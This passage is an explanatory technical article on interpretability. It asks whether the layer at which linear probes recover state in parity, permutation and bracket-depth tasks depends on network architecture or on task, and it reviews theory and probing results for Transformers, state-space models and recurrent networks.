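# Do findings about a neural network's internal representations depend on its architecture or on its task?

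## The question, the network types and the tasks

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Many of its findings are about where in a network a piece of information can be found. A researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal activity and reports the layer at which the probe can recover the information. Suppose a probe recovers the state of a computation at layer 3 of a Transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. This finding may be true of Transformers in general. It may instead reflect the task, in which case other types of network would solve it in the same order. Or it may be true only of the one trained model that the researcher examined.

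How widely a finding applies depends on whether it comes from the network's architecture or its task. The field mainly studies Transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists whether results transfer to other architectures as an open problem. Developers have begun to build language models on other designs. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied one of these models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, which combines attention (the mechanism of the Transformer) with layers of Mamba-2, a state-space model. A finding that applies only to Transformers might hold for some layers of such a model and fail for the rest.

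"State" means what a model must store about the input so far to answer correctly. The simplest example is parity. The input is a string of 0s and 1s, and at each position the model must classify the number of 1s so far as odd or even. For the string 1 0 1 1, the running counts are 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the correct answers are odd, odd, even and odd. The model needs only one bit of state, which flips on each 1 and stays the same on each 0.

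### Parity in three types of network

A recurrent network follows that recipe most directly. It keeps a memory vector h and updates it one input at a time with a nonlinear rule, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input at position t. The two common kinds are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which use learned gates to set how much of the old memory to keep at each step. Because f is nonlinear, it can compute the flip, and a single layer can hold the running parity. Training is slower because it has to go through the positions in order.

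A state-space model (SSM) such as Mamba also carries a memory forward, but under a more restricted rule. Wang and Reid write one layer as

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ,

where s is the memory and y the layer's output. In Mamba the multipliers vary with the current input, but the old memory only ever enters through multiplication and addition. The update is linear in the memory, and this is what allows parallel training. (The wider class of networks with linear memory updates goes by the name of linear RNNs; it includes Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.) On 1 0 1 1 such a layer could keep A at 1 and add 1 for every 1 it meets, which gives the count. The count is not yet the parity, so some later nonlinear step has to convert it. Alternatively the memory could start at +1 and change sign at every 1, and then the sign is the parity. That requires a negative multiplier, which standard Mamba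 does not allow.

A Transformer works on all positions at once, layer by layer, and has no memory vector that it updates from one position to the next. In each layer, attention gives every position a set of weights over itself and earlier positions, which sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the information at those positions. A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Information can therefore move any distance within one layer, but a chain of dependent steps must be spread across successive layers.

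*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) describes several methods by which a Transformer could track a state, giving rules for what each position holds after each layer. The rules are written for reorderings of objects but also apply to parity. In the step-by-step method, each position uses the finished answer from the position before it, so the correct state advances by one position per layer. In the pairwise method, each position merges with the position one back, then two back, then four back, doubling the stretch of input it covers each time. In the parallel method, the number of layers does not grow with the length of the string. For parity, attention could take a plain average of the inputs so far, and an MLP that also receives the position could turn that average into a count and the count into odd or even.

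The table gives what each method would hold on 1 0 1 1.

| Network and method | Place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | output | odd | odd | even | odd |
| LSTM or GRU | memory, layer 1 | odd | odd | even | odd |
| SSM, counting | memory, layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SSM, sign flips | memory, layer 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Transformer, parallel | layer 1, after attention | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
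| Transformer, parallel | layer 1, after MLP | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Transformer, pairwise | layer 1 | odd | odd | odd (last two inputs only) | even (last two inputs only) |
| Transformer, pairwise | layer 2 | odd | odd | even | odd |
| Transformer, step by step | layer 1 | odd | odd | own input only | own input only |
| Transformer, step by step | layer 2 | odd | odd | even | own input only |
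| Transformer, step by step | layer 3 | odd | odd | even | odd |

So in theory, the same architecture trained on the same task can have the finished answer at layer 1, 2 or 3, depending on the method it learns.

### Two further tasks

Parity is unusual in that it depends only on how many 1s the input contains, not on their order. Order does matter in permutation composition, where the input is a sequence of reorderings and the model must give the arrangement that results after each one. Three objects have six possible arrangements, and the set of their reorderings is called S3; S5 is the version with five objects. For example, if the objects start as A B C and the two moves are "swap the first two" and "send the first to the back", the sequence swap, send, swap produces B A C, then A C B, then C A B. Starting again from A B C, send followed by swap gives C B A, whereas swap followed by send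 gave A C B.

The other task is Dyck depth. The input is a well-nested string of brackets, and the model must output at each position how many brackets are currently open. For ( [ ] ) the depths are 1, 2, 1, 0.

In *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*, Jiang (2026) trained five architectures (Transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM and GRU) on all three tasks. The paper appeared in June 2026, and by September Jiang had replaced it with a rewritten version, *Refit the Probe*, which makes narrower claims. Jiang uses two bracket types and caps the depth at ten, so there are eleven possible answers, from 0 to 10.

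Dyck depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so tracking it doesn't require a stack, a memory in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. A stack is needed to check that brackets of several types match. The June version treated Dyck depth as stack tracking and contrasted it with parity and S3. The revision reclassifies it as a running update, like the other two tasks, and leaves open which property of a task shapes the result.

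### Reading a layer

Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to the vector it receives. The running sum at a given position is the residual stream. If h₀ is the vector for the input symbol, then, apart from a normalization step, layer k computes

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁),  hₖ = h′ₖ + MLP(h′ₖ),

so that hₖ is h₀ plus everything that layers 1 to k have written. What one layer writes stays available further up unless a later layer cancels it.

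Other architectures can have a residual stream too. Mamba has one, and Jiang stacked the LSTMs and GRUs in blocks with residual connections so that all five networks could be compared on the same kind of vector after each block. But this comparison is incomplete because it leaves out the memory. Wang and Reid point out that in a state-space model the residual stream belongs to the current position, while the memory compresses everything up to that position. In Mamba-2, they recovered more of the known intermediate concepts from the memory than from the residual stream, so a probe that reads only the residual stream can miss a state that the network is carrying.

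Layer numbers are easy to misread. Jiang numbers the four layers of the small networks from 0 to 3, so layer 3 is the last. The widely used Hugging Face software records the activity of Mamba after each block but that of Pythia, a family of open Transformers, before each block, so matching the two by index compares layers that are one step apart.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some quantity. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) described the method under this name. For the activation vector h at some layer, the probe computes scores Wh + b, one per possible answer, and turns them into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the network unchanged. This training problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima, and a low score is unlikely to come from an unlucky fit. If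 the probe does well above chance on strings it has not seen, the quantity is linearly readable at that layer. This does not show that the network uses the quantity, as Li and colleagues stress. A quantity that a linear probe misses may still be present in a nonlinear form.

A layer profile is probe accuracy plotted layer by layer. Its shape can give information about the method a network uses. Li and colleagues calculate that, on a string of eight symbols, a network that works step by step would have the correct state at about one eighth of the positions after layer 1, two eighths after layer 2 and three eighths after layer 3. With the pairwise method, the fractions would be two eighths, four eighths and then all of them. Researchers often summarize a profile in a few numbers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), a study of language models during training, uses the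 first layer at which a two-way probe reaches 60% (the onset), the layer with the highest accuracy (the peak) and the share of layers at 60% or more (the breadth). These summaries are convenient but can mislead. When accuracy is 100% over several layers, as it is for Dyck depth in Jiang's networks, small chance differences in training determine which layer counts as the peak.

Raw accuracies are also hard to compare between tasks, because guessing is easier when there are fewer possible answers. The usual correction is chance-normalized accuracy,

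(a − c)/(1 − c),

where a is the probe's accuracy and c the accuracy of a uniform guess. It gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Take a probe that is right 55% of the time. On parity, with two answers, c is 1/2 and the normalized score is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, barely better than a coin. On Dyck depth, with eleven answers, c is 1/11 and the score is about 0.459/0.909 = 0.51, roughly halfway to perfect.

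The correction is only as accurate as its value for c. Jiang trained control probes after shuffling the label sequences between strings, which breaks the link between a string and its labels but keeps any link between position and label. These controls reached 50% on parity and 18% on S3, close to uniform guessing. On Dyck depth they reached 24%, against a nominal chance level of 9%, because some depths are much more common at some positions (the first bracket always brings the depth to 1). A probe can therefore get a normalized score of 0.17 on Dyck depth from position alone. This inflates low scores on Dyck depth but has little effect near the top of the scale.

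### Four possible answers

Suppose a table has architectures as rows and tasks as columns, and each cell gives the depth at which the state becomes readable. If that depth depends only on the architecture, the entries in each row will agree, and if it depends only on the task, the entries in each column will agree. If the two interact, predicting an entry requires knowing both its row and its column. If training runs within a single cell disagree when they differ only in their random seed (the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data), the finding may be due to neither architecture nor task. The table below shows a small example with four invented entries.

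| What decides the profile | Transformer, parity | Transformer, Dyck depth | Mamba, parity | Mamba, Dyck depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | early | early | late | late |
| Task | late | early | late | early |
| Both, interacting | late | early | late | late |
| The individual run | early or late | early or late | early or late | early or late |

Real results can mix the patterns in the table. Architecture and task might each shift the profile by a fixed amount. Both would then matter, but a researcher could still predict the profile for a new combination of architecture and task by adding the two shifts. A study of one trained Transformer on one task gives one result for one combination, and that result is compatible with every row of the table.

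The view that the task determines a network's internal representations comes from the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed, as one of three deliberately speculative claims, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that tracks some meaningful property, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. Their evidence came from image classifiers, and they called it anecdotal. For instance, they found units that respond to curves in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which differ in design. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if the hypothesis held in its strongest sense, but would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing if it was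 mostly false. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, likewise noted that much effort spent on small networks may be wasted if no canonical solutions exist.

Later work split the hypothesis into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality holds that networks that learn similar tasks in similar ways converge on the same internal representations. Weak universality holds only that they share the same algorithms or recurring patterns, which different networks may encode differently. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, judged that the evidence favoured the weak form and not the strong one, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reaches much the same conclusion two years later. One reason for this caution is that Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 5% of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models that started from different random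 weights, a result cited in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024). The same review adds that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which may hide features that do recur. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, separated the question of architecture from that of model size, and compared Mamba with a Transformer directly. Two networks could run the same algorithm and still finish it at different depths, so a difference in their layer profiles does not by itself refute weak universality.

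Others read profiles as traits of the architecture. Jiang set out to test one version of this view, in which recurrent networks concentrate the readable state in one layer while attention-based networks spread it over several. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares 21 pretrained Transformers and state-space models, a group in which it includes other linear recurrences. It measures a different quantity, the number of directions that the vectors of a text effectively spread over at each layer. At the output, Transformers kept on average 87% of their highest value and state-space models 55%, but models within a family varied a lot, and DeltaNet, from the second group, kept 93%. Replacing selected trained weights with random ones reversed the order of the two families at the output, so the difference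 between the trained families comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

In the June version, Jiang argued that architecture and task act together, since the same architecture's profile changed with the task. In the revision, Jiang keeps the measured differences but asks researchers to report every profile along with the quantity they trained the model to predict. The revision also gives a reason to take the last row of the table seriously. Chance-normalized accuracy at the third of four layers ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across four Transformers that Jiang trained on parity with different seeds.

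## What theory predicts about where state can appear

Expressivity results establish which functions a type of network can compute under some choice of weights. These limits differ between architectures, which suggests that layer profiles will depend on the architecture. Convergence results give conditions under which two networks that solve the same task must form the same internal representations, which suggests that layer profiles will depend on the task instead.

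### How many layers a state requires

Theorists usually measure expressivity by circuit depth. A circuit is made of simple gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a moderate size can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input gets. These circuits' gates may take any number of inputs, and they include threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. Parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, is in TC0. One layer of gates can test whether the string contains at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A final step then adds the results with alternating signs. On 1 0 1 1 this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the count is odd.

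In the class NC1, each gate takes only a limited number of inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps. NC1 contains everything in TC0 and is widely conjectured to contain problems outside it. The limits below that involve NC1 depend on this conjecture.

These tasks are all finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Parity has two states, S3 has six, S5 has 120, and Dyck depth capped at ten has eleven. The sets of strings these machines can recognize are called the regular languages.

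One nonlinear recurrent layer can run any finite automaton. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) relies on a standard construction for this. For parity, the construction uses four units, one for each pair of previous state (even or odd) and current symbol (0 or 1). The unit for "odd, then 1" receives one signal if the previous state was odd and another if the current symbol is 1, and it switches on only if both arrive. Exactly one unit is on at each step, and it determines the new state. A linear probe can read that state by adding up the units that lead to odd. The state can therefore be linearly readable at layer 1 of an LSTM or GRU, for any of these tasks and at any length.

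A Transformer with a fixed number of layers is more limited. If the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, a few layers of threshold gates can reproduce each of its layers, so the whole network stays within TC0. Tracking S5 is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, no such Transformer can track S5 on strings of every length.

This limit disappears if the number of layers grows slowly with the input length. Each stretch of input defines a table that maps an automaton's starting states to its final states, and the tables for two neighbouring stretches combine into one. A Transformer can therefore combine tables in pairs, as described above, doubling the length each table covers at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers suffice for any regular language on strings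 of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of 64 symbols, and 80 layers for strings of about 262,000. Their construction needs numerical precision that grows slowly with the length, but *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a construction in which the network's width grows instead.

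Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how many layers trained networks need. They trained Transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of moves from A5, the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. For each depth, they recorded how far into a sequence the best run stayed at least 95% accurate. The required depth rose by 4.8 layers with each doubling of the length, close to the 4 in the formula. Their fitted line predicts that 6 layers can handle about 23 moves and 24 layers about 310. Extra width helped far less, with a doubling adding about seven moves in a six-layer network. Because they kept only the best run at each depth, the line describes the best results of training rather than typical ones.

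These results set a lower limit on the layer at which a layer profile can show the finished state. On a long S5 sequence, the finished state at a late position cannot appear in the first layers of a Transformer, though it can appear in the first layer of an LSTM. The limit rules out little on short strings.

### Why S3 is easier than S5

With three objects, a network can replace the ordered sequence of moves with two counts. A "swap" exchanges the first two objects, and a "send" moves the first object to the back. Each of the six arrangements results from zero, one or two sends followed by at most one swap. A swap followed by a send has the same effect as a send in the opposite direction followed by a swap. The network can therefore track whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even, and keep a running sum of the sends modulo 3, adding 1 for a send after an even number of swaps and subtracting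 1 for a send after an odd number.

In the earlier example of swap, send, swap, the number of swaps is even. The one send comes after a single swap, so it counts as −1, which is equivalent to 2 modulo 3. Two sends and no swap turn A B C into C A B, the correct result. Each count takes a fixed depth whatever the length of the string, so S3 is in TC0. With this method, the network has to compute the parity of the swaps before it can add up the sends.

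Mathematicians call a group of reorderings solvable if it breaks down into steps like these, within which order does not matter. S5 is not solvable because separating out the parity of the swaps leaves A5, which does not break down any further even though order still matters in it.

A task based on a solvable group can still be hard to learn in a few layers. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal compared three groups with 60 elements each: the non-solvable group A5; a solvable group in which order matters; and addition modulo 60, in which it does not. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers and state-space models needed more layers for longer sequences on A5, as expected, but also on the solvable group in which order matters. The experiment does not show whether these networks cannot express a fixed-depth solution for that group or whether training has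 difficulty finding one.

### Linear memories and negative multipliers

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 (an earlier state-space model whose multipliers do not vary with the input) and Mamba stay within TC0, as Transformers do, even though they carry a memory forward like a recurrent network. Because the update is linear, one can write the memory as a sum over earlier inputs, each multiplied by all the multipliers that came after it. A nonlinear update cannot be rewritten this way. In Mamba, each component of the memory is multiplied by a single number at each step, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can multiply and add long lists of numbers.

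Parity exposes a further weakness, which does not depend on any conjecture. The sign-flipping memory from the earlier table follows the rule

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁,  h₀ = 1,

where aₜ is −1 if the input is 1 and +1 if the input is 0. Now suppose that the multiplier cannot be negative, and feed the network a string of 1s. Every step applies the same update, hₜ = ahₜ₋₁ + b. If a is below 1, the memory settles towards a fixed value. If a is 1 or more, the memory either stays put or keeps moving in one direction. The correct answer meanwhile alternates between odd and even forever, and after enough steps a network of finite precision can no longer tell one step from the next. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, used this argument to prove that Mamba cannot compute parity at arbitrary length, with any number of layers.

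Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended the proof to linear RNNs whose multiplier is a full matrix, such as DeltaNet. In at least one layer, the matrix must have a negative or complex eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix scales particular directions of the memory. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) adds that the same layer's multipliers must also vary with the input.

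Grazzi and colleagues then tested the change in practice by replacing Mamba's multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised the best score of three runs from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet. A Transformer scored 0.022.

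Negative multipliers are not enough for S3. A string of sends alone requires counting modulo 3, but a memory whose components each have a real multiplier can at best alternate between two values. Cycling through three values requires a rotation, which can be made from two reflections. DeltaNet can apply one reflection per step, which corresponds to swapping two objects. When Grazzi and colleagues restricted the S5 inputs to swaps, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task in a single layer. Mamba did poorly on every version of S5, with or without negative multipliers.

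These theorems also imply that two linear RNNs trained on the same task might hold the state in different places. A Mamba that solves parity on short strings by counting computes the parity only in a later nonlinear step, whereas a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can hold it in its memory.

More recent theory divides the linear RNNs further. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed DeltaNet and a similar model, RWKV-7, in a class slightly above NC1, while Mamba remains in TC0 with the Transformers. Nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that are probably beyond all linear RNNs. The paper's experiments matched this ranking. Only nonlinear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. On multiplying long sequences of matrices, nonlinear networks and DeltaNet-type models succeeded, while Transformers and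 Mamba failed. For tracking state, Mamba is therefore more like a Transformer than an LSTM, and knowing that a network is "recurrent" is not enough to predict what it can do.

### Why Dyck depth is different

Dyck depth is a running sum that adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. Sarrof and colleagues point out that a state-space model can hold this sum in one layer, just as it can count 1s. A recurrent network can do the same.

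Attention can compute almost the same quantity in one layer. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, gave a construction in which every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The output at position t is the average of the +1s and −1s so far, which equals the depth divided by t. For ( [ ] ) the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0, and multiplying them by the positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the depths 1, 2, 1 and 0. The networks they trained on bracket tasks developed internal values that correlated strongly with the values in this construction.

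A linear probe does not even need the multiplication. Suppose that the layer also holds 1/t, which attention can produce by averaging a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Let the probe give each candidate depth k the score

2k · (d/t) − k² · (1/t) = (d² − (d − k)²)/t,

where d is the true depth. The score is highest when k equals d, so the depth is linearly readable straight after one round of attention. The gaps between the scores shrink as t grows, which makes the reading less reliable late in a long string.

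A linear probe cannot read parity from the same information. Attention can supply the number of 1s divided by t, but at any given position a two-way linear probe on these numbers can only place a single cut-off on the count. Counts of 0, 1 and 2 are even, odd and even, so no single cut-off separates even from odd. A network that counts, whether a Transformer or a Mamba, therefore needs an extra nonlinear step for parity but not for Dyck depth. An LSTM or GRU can make both readable at layer 1. Theory thus allows for a difference between tasks that appears in some architectures but not in others, which is the interacting pattern in the table of possible answers.

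Results on length generalization, the ability to solve strings longer than those in training, separate the tasks in the same way. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) worked out which regular languages belong to C-RASP, a small programming language built on counting. Earlier work guarantees that Transformers can generalize to longer strings on tasks in C-RASP, and experiments indicate that they fail on tasks outside it. C-RASP includes bracket strings of capped depth but no task with the structure of a group, which rules out parity, S3 and S5. Sarrof and colleagues proved a similar result for state-space models with nonnegative multipliers, which can handle exactly the regular languages that involve no counting modulo a number. A Transformer that solves parity at its training length has probably learned a method that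 works only near that length, and there may be several such methods it could have learned.

### Convergence forced by the task

In August 2026, Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* gave a mathematical form to the contrary expectation, that the task determines the representation. It starts from an informal principle that Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024: harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. Yamins and Nayebi wanted to explain why artificial networks resemble brains, but their theorems are about pairs of networks in general.

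They define two degrees of similarity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (multiplication by a matrix plus a fixed shift) turns the activations of one into those of the other for every input, without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment is the one that matters for probing, because a linear probe is an affine map, so one can convert any probe for the first network into a probe for the second with exactly the same accuracy. If two networks were weakly aligned at every layer, their layer profiles would be identical.

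One theorem derives strong alignment from weak alignment at two adjacent layers. A ReLU unit passes on positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so its output has a bend at zero. An affine map without loss of information cannot remove this bend. If the networks agree both before and after the nonlinearity, the bends must coincide, and so must the units that cause them. The argument covers only units that the task actually uses. It yields the bound

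share of matched units ≥ m/d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of nonlinear units that any network of the same layout needs there to solve the task. Yamins and Nayebi take m as their measure of how hard the task is.

According to the zippering theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer and have no redundant units, they are also strongly aligned at every earlier layer, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. An approximate version allows some mismatch at the last layer, but the bound on the error can grow with each layer further back.

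The main theorems cover stacks of layers that each apply an affine map and then ReLU or softplus, a smooth variant of ReLU. They require that the networks are minimal, the task is hard, and training does not steer the weights towards the exceptional settings. Yamins and Nayebi say that minimality and the effect of training still need testing. They extend the theory to pairs of Transformers, where the residual stream aligns weakly and the units of the MLPs align strongly, and they expect the core ideas to carry over to recurrent networks.

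These results don't directly cover comparisons between a Transformer and a recurrent network. The zippering argument applies only if each layer of one network corresponds to a layer, or a group of neighbouring layers, of the other. An LSTM can do in one layer a computation for which a Transformer needs more layers as the input grows, and the theorems don't show how to match these layers. The measure m is also relative to a fixed layout, so a task can be hard for one architecture and easy for another.

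The theory also assumes that the task is hard, which fits parity and its relatives poorly. The recurrent construction for parity used four memory units. If a layer had 64 units and the task required only four, the bound would guarantee a match for only one unit in sixteen. Yamins and Nayebi recommend complex, natural tasks over reduced ones because simple tasks allow many solutions. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues in which recurrent networks trained from different seeds developed more similar dynamics on harder tasks. Disagreement between networks trained on parity would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

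### From what is possible to what training finds

Expressivity theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and Sarrof and colleagues state that theirs do not address learning. For example, a Transformer can represent parity, but only in what they call sharp minima, where a small change to the weights makes the result much worse, and training rarely reaches them.

The theorems also mostly don't determine which layer the state appears in. They can rule out a layer as too early, but they don't require a network to compute the state as soon as it can. All five architectures that Jiang trained can in principle compute Dyck depth by the first of their four layers, but a trained network could still compute it only at the last.

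In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained a DeltaNet with 280 million parameters to follow S5 through Python code that rearranges variables and occasionally prints some of them. Each layer of such a network has several parallel memories, called heads. The theory requires at least one head to use eigenvalues near −1, but it does not specify the layer. In the trained network, a single head in layer 12 did so consistently. When Siems and colleagues gradually restricted that head to nonnegative eigenvalues, the network predicted the state much less accurately, while the same restriction on any other head in the layer made no difference.

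## Layer-by-layer probing of five architectures on three tasks

Jiang measured at which layer the state becomes readable in trained networks, for every combination of five architectures and three tasks. For each of the 15 combinations, Jiang trained four networks from different seeds on 50,000 sequences of 40 symbols. Each network has four layers and a residual stream of 128 numbers per position. The Transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 have about 830,000 parameters each, the LSTM about 530,000 and the GRU about 398,000.

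Jiang then trained a separate linear probe on the residual stream after each layer to predict the correct answer at each position. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the chance-normalized accuracy (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) over the four runs.

| Task | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.106 ± 0.012 | 0.394 ± 0.175 | 0.659 ± 0.288 | 0.999 ± 0.003 |
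| Parity | Mamba | 0.107 ± 0.007 | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.454 ± 0.099 | 0.997 ± 0.004 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 0.114 ± 0.012 | 0.229 ± 0.044 | 0.431 ± 0.081 | 0.999 ± 0.001 |
| Parity | LSTM | 0.100 ± 0.010 | 0.140 ± 0.009 | 0.203 ± 0.018 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 0.428 ± 0.381 | 0.516 ± 0.333 | 0.819 ± 0.362 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| S3 | Transformer | 0.181 ± 0.011 | 0.285 ± 0.015 | 0.455 ± 0.049 | 0.913 ± 0.040 |
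| S3 | Mamba | 0.166 ± 0.003 | 0.303 ± 0.013 | 0.555 ± 0.032 | 0.996 ± 0.001 |
| S3 | Mamba-2 | 0.178 ± 0.004 | 0.275 ± 0.017 | 0.442 ± 0.027 | 0.948 ± 0.018 |
| S3 | LSTM | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.192 ± 0.088 | 0.263 ± 0.079 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| S3 | GRU | 0.243 ± 0.100 | 0.308 ± 0.084 | 0.841 ± 0.319 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dyck depth | Transformer | 0.993 ± 0.004 | 0.999 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
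| Dyck depth | Mamba | 0.811 ± 0.093 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dyck depth | Mamba-2 | 0.829 ± 0.069 | 0.999 ± 0.001 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dyck depth | LSTM | 0.732 ± 0.066 | 0.998 ± 0.004 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |
| Dyck depth | GRU | 0.942 ± 0.063 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

The useful comparisons between architectures are at layers 0 to 2. A network computes its answer from its last layer, layer 3, so a probe there will do well on any network that has learned the task. The Transformer and Mamba-2 score lower at layer 3 on S3, probably because they had not fully learned that task.

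### Differences between tasks and between architectures

Jiang summarizes each profile by the first layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the best for that architecture and task. On parity and S3, this is layer 3 for the Transformer, the state-space models and the recurrent networks. On Dyck depth, it is layer 0 for the Transformer, layer 1 for the recurrent networks, and layer 1 or 2 for the state-space models. The Transformer's layer 0 is a borderline case. Its 0.993 corresponds to a raw accuracy of 99.4%, just outside the limit, but a probe that Jiang fitted at that layer for the erasure experiments was fully accurate.

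The Transformer's result on Dyck depth agrees with the theory that one round of averaging attention is enough to make the depth linearly readable. In the June version, Jiang also examined the attention weights in layer 0. All four heads had almost the same pattern, attending to the whole string so far with some preference for recent symbols, and none specialized in counting brackets. This pattern is close to the construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues.

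The other architectures do worse than the Transformer at layer 0 on Dyck depth, and the position-only baseline does not explain the gap. If we take the 24% accuracy of the control probes as chance level instead of 9%, the LSTM's score falls from 0.73 to 0.68 and Mamba's from 0.81 to 0.77. Both are still well below the Transformer's.

The shape of the layer profiles changes between parity and Dyck depth, but the Transformer is ahead of Mamba, Mamba-2 and the LSTM on both. Its average is above theirs at layers 1 and 2 on parity and at layer 0 on Dyck depth. Parity becomes readable gradually in the Transformer and only at the end in Mamba and the recurrent networks. Dyck depth is readable at once in the Transformer and builds up in the others. Jiang describes this contrast as a swap of roles, but the order of the architectures changes less than that suggests.

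S3 fits the description less well, because gradual build-up is not unique to the Transformer on this task. Mamba-2 has almost the same profile, and its scores differ from the Transformer's by at most 0.013 over the first three layers. Mamba-2 is closer to the Transformer than to Mamba, which reaches 0.555 at layer 2.

On parity and S3 at layer 2, the two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, differ from each other more than either differs from the Transformer. The LSTM has the lowest average of the five architectures on every task at layers 0 and 1, and on parity and S3 at layer 2. The GRU has the highest average on parity and S3 at layers 0, 1 and 2. Whether a network uses recurrence or attention cannot by itself explain these differences.

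The contrast between parity and Dyck depth also appears during training, at least in the one seed for which Jiang shows it. On parity, raw probe accuracy at Mamba's last layer jumped from below 60% to above 99% within about 1,500 training steps, while the Transformer's layers improved over many thousands. Dyck depth was almost perfectly readable from the Transformer at the first checkpoint, after 195 steps, but became readable in Mamba one layer after another. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also found that depth becomes readable early in the training of two-layer Transformers, although they trained theirs to predict closing brackets, not depth.

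Changing a parameter of a task, while keeping the same kind of task, can also shift the layer-by-layer profile. *Emergent Latent-State Computation under Stochastic Volatility* (2026) studies a Transformer that receives a time series whose volatility, the size of its fluctuations, follows a hidden cycle. The stage at which a linear probe can first recover the hidden state depends on the length of the cycle. For the longer cycles, of 178 and 365 steps, the state is already readable after an early normalization step. In a plain feed-forward network, by contrast, readability rises after the first block and then increases gradually.

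### How much of the variation belongs to the task

The averages in the table are enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from the task and how much from the architecture. Jiang does not report such a split, so the figures below are a new calculation from the published averages. It writes each score at a given layer as

score = overall average + task shift + architecture shift + remainder.

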